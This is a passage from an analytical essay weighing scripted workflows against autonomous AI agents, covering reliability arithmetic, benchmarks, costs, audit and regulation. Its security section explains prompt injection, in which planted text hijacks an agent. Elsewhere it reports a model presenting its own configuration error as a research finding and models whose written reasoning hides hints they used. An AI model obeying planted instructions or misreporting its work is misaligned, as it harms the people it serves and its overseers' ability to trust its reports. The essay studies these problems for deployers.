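*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reports the main contrary result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed less often with the full procedure in its prompt than under LangGraph, a popular tool for building graphs of this kind. In 200 simulated conversations per approach in each of three areas, moving from the prompt to LangGraph raised the failure rate from 11.5% to 24% for travel bookings, from 0.5% to 9% for technical support and from 5% to 17% for insurance claims. Some of the LangGraph conversations repeated questions or skipped whole phases.

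In that experiment, though, an extra model call chose each branch. The result is good evidence against splitting a conversation into nodes and having a model choose the next one. We can infer little from it about a workflow like the shop's, where the branches depend on a date and a price in a database.

Claims that scripting reduces variance also need care. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) ran two small models about 100 times on each of two four-step tasks. Fixing the order of steps and the tool for each step made the runs significantly more alike in one of the four combinations of model and task, and less alike in two. The remaining variation was in the wording of the plan the model wrote before starting. When Dhage then required a fixed format for the plan and logged a standard version of it, exact matches rose to 98–100%. Much of that gain comes from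 the logging, because the tool calls and results of successful runs already varied little.

### Turning agent runs into code

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) proposed that source code should fix the branches and tool calls while the model reasons only within predefined steps. Researchers have also begun to have models write the workflow itself. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model write the workflow's code once, before deployment. On 400 structured tasks, 96% of the programs worked, and tests caught the other 4% before they could be used. After about 17 transactions, the method became cheaper than calling a model each time. Repeated runs of the compiled code always gave the same output, while a model called each time did so 95% of the time.

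Ordinary code worked much less well for reading invoices. On 5,680 invoices, code that relied on text patterns extracted 20% of the key fields correctly. Code that called a model to extract them got 80% right, the same as a model working alone. Ordinary code can decide what to do with an invoice, but finding the customer's name on a badly scanned page still takes a model.

Workflows can also be built from an agent's successful runs. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent doing three kinds of everyday task in simulated apps, such as deleting all songs released before a given year. A second agent turned the records for each kind of task into a workflow graph, and the graph for deleting songs ran without a model. The graphs succeeded on all 30 new cases, and the original agent succeeded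 on 29. The median run cost 98 times less with the graphs and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The savings covered the cost of building each graph after 31 to 50 uses.

With only one recorded run, the compiler wrongly treated details of that run as part of the procedure. The graph for changing alarms then solved 4 of 10 new cases, and the one for deleting songs solved 2. With three recorded runs, both graphs solved every new case. But these cases repeated requests that the compiler could already have been given and changed only the users and their data, so the result doesn't show how a graph would handle a new kind of request.

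*TraceCompiler*, by El Yadouni and Li (2026), tackles the same weakness by classifying every value in a tool call as a constant, user input, a copy or transformation of an earlier result, or a decision that still needs a model. García-Carrasco and colleagues note in their review that the system does not compile a task if the records leave an irreversible action ambiguous. El Yadouni and Li did not measure the cost of compiling, so they claim no overall saving.

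*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) provides the most useful record from live use, describing a system on Microsoft's cloud network. The system sends each new kind of incident to an agent, which can investigate freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. After at least ten successful runs, 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, the procedure can become a workflow in which a model only interprets and classifies. After 50 more successful runs and a human review of the logic, it can become a script. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by scripts rose from zero to about 45%, while the agent's share fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% as the number of incidents doubled. Malik is reporting on his own employer's system, without a control group.

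Unlike most of the survey evidence, these figures cover the same system at two dates, and they show a deployer taking choices away from a model. The deployer did this largely to save money on problems the agent had already solved. The change also removed the human approval that the agent had needed before it altered the network. A finished script relies on checks made in advance, so one review of the code replaces many reviews of individual actions. Malik considers this safer because reviewers can examine the logic before it runs. However, although the model makes fewer choices, the system as a whole changes more of the network without anyone watching.

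### What scripting costs

Writing a good procedure takes a lot of work. Kharrat and van Leuken rate the effort of building an agent as low for the first five levels and medium to high for Agent Script. They warn that a single script for 500 kinds of IT request would be a "maintenance nightmare", because any policy change could break something elsewhere. Older rule-based systems had the same problem. Balaji and colleagues had a model draft ten procedure graphs in under an hour, but a panel of five contact-centre workers unanimously approved only four of them.

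Some of the improvement credited to scripts probably comes from writing the procedure out in detail. Before enforcing anything, Schabert and Peters rewrote their procedures to specify the exact tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle unusual cases. That alone raised one model's accuracy from 61% to 83%, although the model got some of the extra correct answers by skipping the procedure.

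Even a careful procedure leaves out some cases. Salesforce's *The “Intern” in the Machine* describes a service agent that had started recommending competitors' software to customers. The company told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to people who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce then replaced the rule with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest. The refund workflow would fail in the same way if a neighbour took in the kettle and kept it for five weeks. It would refuse the refund on the basis of a correct delivery date and give the customer a link to staff.

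A workflow can guide a model without blocking its actions. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compile, Then Page* that hard blocks work badly in conversations, because customers change their minds and evidence can arrive in several valid orders. Their system shows the model only the current part of the procedure and records any departure from it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a capable model, passed 70.4% of banking tasks with the procedure in its original text, 86.4% with it rewritten as a program, and 92.8% when shown the program one part at a time. GPT-4o-mini also did better with the full program, passing 75.2%, but fell to 48.8% when shown one part at a time. Soft guidance leaves room for exceptions, but it needs a model that can reliably track where it is in the procedure.

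The model also keeps some discretion inside each node, and a small judgement there can decide the whole case. In Balaji and colleagues' tests, a model replaced a customer's credit score of 720 with 700, a number from an example in the tool's description. Trooskens and colleagues give a sample workflow for deciding whether an insurer should cover a diabetes drug. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in a few fields, and code approves the drug if the field for type 2 diabetes is true. The code sends an implausible blood-sugar reading to a person, but it can't detect a diagnosis that the model misread. The log would show an approval under version 1.0 of the rules, with no sign of the error.

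## Why a high success rate can still be too unpredictable

Developers of deployed agents say reliability is their main difficulty. It is hard to achieve partly because the chance of failure compounds over many steps. Suppose a run has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the run fails if any step fails. The run then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 99% each, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one run in five fails. To complete 99% of these 20-step runs, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

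A script reduces the number of steps that the model can get wrong. If the developers code 15 of the 20 steps and the code never fails, the model handles only five. If it gets each of those right 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If each coded step works only 99.9% of the time, the success rate is still about 94%.

In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, a piece for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Reeve and Behrens use the same arithmetic to warn companies about long chains of model steps. If each of five steps succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed only 33% of the time. They add that anything below 99% reliability forces most businesses to check every output, which cancels the savings. That threshold can't hold in general, because it ignores how much harm an error does and how easily someone can catch it.

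### Clustered errors and repairs

Real errors are rarely independent. If 20 steps each succeed 99% of the time, the run's success rate can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no two errors fall in the same run, and 99% if a run with one error has errors at every step. Independent errors would give 82%, which is close to the worst case.

Suppose 95% of refund requests are easy and the model never makes a mistake on them, but it gets each step wrong 20% of the time on the other 5%. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 95% of runs succeed. This is more than if the same errors were spread evenly across all requests, because most of them occur in runs that have already failed.

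*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this kind of clustering. Models attempted 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts retailer, and the best model of December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning, while stronger ones failed when a task required them to infer something unstated. In one case, GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, which made the request a return.

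Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, which pⁿ doesn't account for. Another customer of the simulated retailer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", a brand stored in the database as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. A script with an exact-match search would have given the wrong answer every time, unless its developers had anticipated the extra space.

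If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, this effectively raises each step's chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 99% and r at 50%, all 20 steps succeed about 90% of the time. With r at 90%, they all succeed 98% of the time, which is better than the version with 15 coded steps. So scripting can lower reliability if the agent was good at repairing its errors and the script removes its chance to do so.

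But an agent can only repair errors that it can see and undo. Ritchie and colleagues also observed Claude Sonnet 4.5 look up a customer using an email address it had made up, then correct itself because the search failed. If the address had belonged to another customer, the search would have succeeded and the agent would have had no obvious sign of the error. A payment to the wrong person would be even harder to correct.

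### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an agent attempts the same task k times, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k is qᵏ. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70% success rate. Its pass@3 is about 97%, but its pass^3 is only 34%.

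Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k and showed how to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimates are

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researcher then averages over all the tasks. For example, eight runs contain 28 possible pairs. If six of the runs succeed, both members succeed in 15 of those pairs and at least one succeeds in 27, so pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%.

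Pass@k suits work that can be checked easily and reliably. A programmer can have a model write five versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that passes. A refund agent normally gets one attempt per customer, and the money is sent before anyone can compare that attempt with others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a model can find some solutions but doesn't find them consistently. That may encourage a developer who plans to train the model further, but it is of little help to a company that has to deploy the current version. Even for the developer, pass@k doesn't predict how well the training will work.

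Pass^k can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. A steady agent that always solves the same 70% of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 70%, while an erratic agent that solves each task 70% of the time has a pass^3 of 34%. A deployer can test the steady agent, learn which kinds of request it fails on and send those to staff, but can't do this with the erratic agent because it is equally likely to fail on any request. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks similarly, into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never.

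*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes the 34% as the chance of handling three consecutive requests without failure, and calls pass^k the true measure of readiness for production. This overstates what pass^k measures. Consecutive requests usually come from different customers with different problems, and if those problems arrive at random, the steady agent also has only a 34% chance of getting three in a row right. The expected number of errors depends only on the average success rate. Pass^k also shows whether the same tasks keep failing, and so whether two customers with the same complaint can expect the same answer.

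### Consistency from 2024 to 2026

Yao and colleagues tested agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to follow a written policy while looking up and changing records. Software compared the final database with the correct one and checked that the customer had received the necessary information. GPT-4o, one of the best models of mid-2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it solved only about 25% of them on all eight attempts.

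Those scores are now out of date, but they show that the pⁿ model can underestimate an agent's consistency. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, it would have solved only 0.61⁸, or 2%, of them on all eight attempts. It managed 25% because it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The benchmark also had faults. According to *J-tau* (2026), even revised versions contain tasks that are impossible or have no single correct outcome, and an impossible task counts as a failure for every agent.

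*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to measure consistency. It ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and from τ-bench's airline set. It left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them.

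Each task's consistency score was (2q − 1)², where q is the share of its five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score, which also covered reworded requests, tool faults and the models' confidence in their answers, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

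Flat consistency can hide real progress. An agent that used to fail a task in all five runs and now solves it in four has become far more useful, but its consistency score for that task has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The result still matters to deployers, because an agent that succeeds four times out of five is risky to let use the refund tool unsupervised. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for all the models on τ-bench, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

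*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tests newer models on analytical tasks with several stages. It groups the tasks as "go", "divert" and "stop", and gave 13 agents three attempts at each. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at a task, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. Failures on these tasks tended to recur when an agent tried again. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 and pass@3 scores were identical, so it must have got each task either right every time or wrong every time. One of the strongest models therefore behaved like the steady agent on one kind of task, but this doesn't show that it would on another.

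Task length matters as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from an independent evaluator of AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes a person and fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR (2026) gives the general formula, in which h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

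```
horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
```

With an h of eight hours and a β of 1, the horizon is two hours at 80% success and about five minutes at 99%. A bank would therefore learn very little from an accurate announcement of an eight-hour agent about what it could leave the agent to do alone.

Real success rates can fall more gradually with task length than pⁿ implies. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, put its horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%. The exact values are doubtful because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026. If the agent had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, as pⁿ implies, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. It failed more often on short tasks than pⁿ predicts and less often on long ones, so a task's length is only a rough guide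 to its difficulty. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is uncertain how long a task the strongest models can complete.

### What one error costs

A success rate is of little use to a deployer who doesn't know what staff time and errors cost. Suppose a script settles 70% of a company's cases and sends the other 30% to staff, at $8 a case. The average staff cost across all cases is then $2.40. An agent could handle every case, but each undetected error costs $400. This example ignores both systems' running costs and assumes for now that the script and the staff make no mistakes.

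The agent breaks even with the script at an error rate of 0.6%, where errors at $400 each average $2.40 a case. At 99% accuracy, errors average $4.00 a case, so the script is cheaper. A check that costs $0.50 a case and catches 90% of those errors would leave one undetected error in a thousand cases. Those errors would average $0.40 a case, bringing the total to $0.90.

| Design | Staff | Undetected errors | Check | Total per case |
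|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, with 30% of cases sent to staff | $2.40 | – | – | $2.40 |
| Agent, 99% accurate | – | $4.00 | – | $4.00 |
| Same agent, check catches 90% of errors | – | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 |
| Same agent, check catches 50% of errors | – | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

At these invented prices, the check has to catch at least 52.5% of the errors for the agent to match the script. A second model doing the check could easily catch fewer than that if it shares the first one's misunderstandings, even if it scores well on a general test of error-spotting.

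Staff also have to handle the cases that the check flags. Handling the errors it catches adds only about $0.07 a case. False alarms could cost more, but the check would have to flag about 18% of the correct cases before the script became cheaper again.

The harder problem for a cautious company is finding out whether its agent's error rate is above or below 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a test of 100 cases would show no errors more than half the time. A company needs about 500 consecutive correct results, on cases that resemble its real ones, to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. It may need to repeat the test when the model changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms set the minimum acceptable results before testing begins. It also advises against merging the results into one score, because a good average could hide a rare and expensive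 failure. A script with a few dozen branches is much easier to approve, since a tester can try every branch.

### How able the current agents are

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, a result that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

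That is a large gain in 13 months, and anyone who designed a workflow around the agents of 2025 has good reason to test again. But a client would still reject nearly six projects in ten. Whether that matters depends on how well the client can judge the work. Suppose a client can inspect an agent's attempt for $30 and hire a freelancer for $200 if the attempt is unusable. Trying the agent first costs an average of $30 + 0.587 × $200, or about $147, plus the agent's fee. Because the client sees the failures, the agent can be worth using even though it fails more often than it succeeds. The 99% accurate agent in the table is not worth using because the refund company doesn't see its failures.

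Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work and got a more discouraging result. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Every task would still have needed revision or a fresh start. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.

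In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that chose between them on benchmark scores alone would have missed this large difference.

No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always look hard. Epoch's results also measure something different from the Remote Labor Index's, because Epoch's percentages give credit for each requirement an agent meets, whereas the index counts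 only complete successes.

An agent can do most of the work correctly and still fully complete few tasks. EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports a software vendor's test of 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models averaged 85% to 91%, but they fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. The same arithmetic as before can produce this gap. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently 90% of the time, it meets all ten only 35% of the time.

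### Whether people are more predictable

The cost comparison assumed that staff make no mistakes, which made the script design look cheaper than it is. If staff get 1% of their cases wrong and each error costs the same $400, the script design costs $3.60 a case instead of $2.40, which is still less than the unchecked agent's $4.00. If staff get more than about 1.3% wrong, the unchecked agent is cheaper. A company that demands 99.4% accuracy from an agent but has never measured its own staff's accuracy may be turning down an improvement.

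Benchmarks offer little help in comparing the reliability of agents and people, because many of them treat human work as the correct answer. The Remote Labor Index, for example, includes only reference projects that a professional completed successfully. It leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or delivered unusable work, so it doesn't measure how often clients who hire a person are disappointed.

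The comparison also depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose the shop processes 10,000 refunds with a 1% error rate. If the errors are independent, it should expect 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the errors in any two cases instead have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation becomes √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)), where n is now the number of cases and p is the error rate. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100. The shop should still expect 100 errors on average, but it has to be ready for batches with several hundred.

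Fifty copies of one model may well misread an unclear policy in the same way, while fifty clerks are likely to misread it in different ways unless they learned from the same faulty manual. A script is worse than either in this respect, because it repeats an error in every case that fits, as the shop's order-date rule did. But a script's errors are easy to reproduce, so once someone finds one, the shop can search its records for every affected customer and correct the rule once. An inconsistent agent may handle the case properly when an engineer runs it again, which makes the fault harder to trace.

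A clerk who is unsure about a case can also ask a colleague before paying. An agent could similarly refer doubtful cases to a clerk if its confidence were a good guide to its errors. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each task, and they distinguish *calibration* from *discrimination*. When a calibrated agent reports 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. An agent discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that gets 90% of its cases right and reports 90% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help to choose which refunds to send to a clerk.

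Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's more open-ended ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can also mistake its own error for a finding. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

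## Accountability, security and the demand for fixed procedures

A company has to answer for its errors as well as pay for them, so it may prefer a scripted workflow to an agent, even if the agent makes fewer errors. Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents*, make this case for banks and law firms. In one example, a law firm wants to review contracts faster. Code identifies the type of contract and the parties, and model calls copy out key clauses, such as termination and liability. Rules compare the clauses with the firm's policy, a model drafts a summary, and a lawyer signs it off. If a client or regulator asks how the firm reached its recommendation, the firm can point to these steps.

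The argument behind this advice runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody must answer for each action a system takes.
2. Answering for an action requires showing which procedure the system followed.
3. An agent's path varies from run to run, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones.
4. So the organisation must fix the procedure beforehand.

### The airline and its chatbot

Courts already hold companies responsible for what their software tells customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot said travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Another page of the same website ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information.

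In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The legal test was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, regardless of whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, although people often cite the case as a warning about language models. The airline would presumably also have lost if a scripted menu had contained the same wrong sentence. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. Other courts don't have to follow it because it is a small-claims decision.

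The ruling supports the claim that somebody must be accountable, but it gives companies a reason to be accurate rather than to adopt a fixed procedure. A fixed procedure could still help a company show that it took reasonable care. A list of lawyer-approved replies would be simple evidence of that, and good test results for an agent might be as well.

### What regulators and auditors require

None of the main rules for banks, listed companies or high-risk AI in Europe requires a deterministic system, but some of them make a scripted workflow easier to defend than an autonomous agent.

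US bank regulators have long published guidance on "models", by which they mean methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. It recommends that banks manage the risk of model errors by testing a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and having independent experts challenge it.

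The guidance excludes deterministic rule-based software and, in a footnote, generative and agentic AI as too new. If a bank ran the shop's refund system, neither the script nor the agent would be covered. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of agents. By June, regulators were questioning banks about AI but not yet prescribing what they should do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

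A cautious bank may find this silence harder to deal with than a strict rule. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers must work out the controls for agents themselves. It also warns that standard insurance policies leave large gaps in cover for generative AI, so a bank might have to pay for its agent's errors itself.

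In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists measures they may take, such as naming an owner for each use and documenting which actions the system can perform. Banks may also adapt their testing to non-determinism, which suggests that the OCC does not expect them to eliminate it.

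Financial audits give companies a more practical reason to prefer scripts. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the US standard for auditing a listed company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. These controls must give reasonable assurance that records reflect transactions in reasonable detail and that the company spends money only as management has authorised. An agent that logged every payment and stayed within an authorised limit could meet both conditions.

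But an auditor has to test a control directly and can't conclude that it works just because no errors have turned up, so an agent's low error rate wouldn't be enough. If a fully automated control hasn't changed since its last test, and the company's safeguards over program changes, access and computer operations still work, the auditor can rely on it without repeating last year's specific tests. The date check in the refund script could qualify. A model step would have more trouble qualifying, because its vendor may update the model and the same input can produce a different output. A company that prefers an agent can choose to pay for the extra testing.

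*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026) shows what the alternative might involve. This guidance from COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for internal control, covers agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. It recommends that companies treat generative AI's outputs as "claims requiring validation", because the technology is probabilistic. It also recommends that they give each tool a named owner with the authority to change it, and control changes to prompts as strictly as changes to other system settings.

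The EU AI Act has the most direct rules on records and oversight. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, so they probably wouldn't cover a refund agent. A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life, and a person must be able to oversee it, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign this oversight to competent people and generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act also calls for consistent performance but doesn't require identical outputs.

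These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment, described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so a lender that used only a script, even a bad one, could avoid the duties altogether.

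### Records, reasons and repeatability

Most of these rules require a record of what happened and proof that somebody authorised it. The scaffold can log every tool call and result, so an agent can supply the record even though nobody could have listed its steps beforehand. Unpredictable steps are therefore a smaller problem than they first appear.

An agent's explanation of its path can't be fully trusted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a now outdated model, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. People aren't necessarily better at explaining their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson had shoppers choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair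 on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Organisations that accept a clerk's account of a decision are therefore also relying on fairly weak evidence.

When a script produces a result, the rule it applied is the real explanation, because that rule determined the result. Steps performed by a model can't be explained this way. Bulycheva and Schmedders' law firm could show a client which clauses the model had copied out, but not why it had missed one, so their claim that the firm can explain exactly how it produced a recommendation is too strong.

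Scripts do make it easier to show what would have changed a decision. If the refund script rejects a customer's claim, the shop can change the delivery date and run the script again to see whether she would have been paid. With an agent, the shop would need many runs and would get only a probability of a refund. If the agent approves a certain borderline claim 90% of the time, two customers with identical claims of that kind will get different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Some customers will find that unfair even if the agent makes fewer errors overall than the script.

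Equal treatment matters much more for loans and welfare benefits than for kettles. US lenders must give refused applicants the specific reasons. That is a good argument for having code make the final decision, but not for scripting everything before it. An agent could search for the delivery record in any order, and code could then apply the 30-day rule to the date the agent found. Accountability is therefore a good reason for fixed rules where a system decides something about a person or commits money, but a much weaker reason for fixing the order of every step.

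### Untrusted text and permissions

Security is a separate reason for fixed paths, and it would remain even if agents almost never made ordinary mistakes. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake part of the material for an instruction. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model will read. If the model has permission to act, the attacker can use that permission. Emett warns that such inputs can expose data or hijack a process.

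An agent's success rate on ordinary cases is a poor measure of its security, because attackers choose their inputs. If only one in a thousand hostile messages gets past the agent's defences, an attacker who sends a thousand independent variations has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker can then send that one again.

A workflow limits what the hostile text can set off. In the shop's refund workflow, code sets the amount and checks whose order it is, so planted instructions could get the attacker at most a $100 refund on their own recent order, which they could also get by lying about the damage. The reply could still contain a false promise, though, like the one Air Canada had to pay for.

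The shop could put the same checks inside an agent's refund tool and get the same ceiling on refunds. A fixed path adds control over combinations of actions. An agent that can read customer records and send emails may leak the records, though each permission looks harmless alone. With ten tools, there are already 90 ways to use one and then another, and the developers would have to consider them all. A workflow allows only the sequences the developers laid out. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework for US bank examiners treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can target.

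Companies seem aware of the problem, at least with data. In HFS Research's survey of very large companies, only 12% said that agents "are trusted to access and use sensitive data responsibly", which HFS Research summarises as being comfortable with broad access. Another 53% allowed access under clear rules for particular uses, 26% allowed limited access under strict oversight, and 8% actively restricted it. In the small group of most mature companies, 59% were comfortable with broad access. These answers show caution about what agents can access, so they aren't evidence that companies script them.

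### How organisations control their staff

The strongest objection to the accountability argument is that organisations already delegate to people without scripting their every move. Auditors accept this. The PCAOB standard states that internal control depends on human diligence and is subject to lapses in judgment, but it still requires reasonable assurance. Companies manage the risk with authority limits, separation of duties, sampling and sanctions. If those controls are good enough for a clerk who makes more errors than the agent, it seems odd to require the agent to follow a script.

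Authority limits carry over well to agents, because software can enforce a $100 limit every time, while a clerk can forget it. But agents work so fast that they also need a limit on the total. With a limit of $100 per case, a clerk who handles 40 cases a day can pay out at most $4,000, while an agent that handles 5,000 can pay out up to $500,000.

Separation of duties is harder to reproduce. Companies have one employee request a payment and another approve it, partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to steal. If each independently misses 5% of bad payments, one bad payment in 400 gets past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first model and misses the same payments, one in 20 gets through. The same planted text may also fool both copies. Emett suggests cross-checking outputs across independent models, which could help, but a company would have to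 measure how often those models fail on the same cases. A person or code makes a more convincing second reviewer.

Sampling works at least as well on an agent as on a clerk, since the logs can cover every action and another program can search them. But a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a clerk's habits usually change slowly. Samples taken before the replacement may then be a poor guide to how the agent behaves after it.

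A clerk may follow the rules partly for fear of losing the job, but that threat doesn't work on an AI agent. A company can still sanction the people responsible for the agent. Emett recommends naming owners who are accountable for outcomes and setting clear consequences for negligent oversight. Those owners then have a strong reason to ask for a scripted workflow, because their careers depend on conduct that nobody can predict.

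So the comparison with staff weakens the case for scripting everything but doesn't remove it. Limits and sampling can replace much of what a script does. Where a company would normally rely on a second person's check or on fear of dismissal, it needs a substitute, and a fixed rule is often the cheapest.

### Whom the script protects

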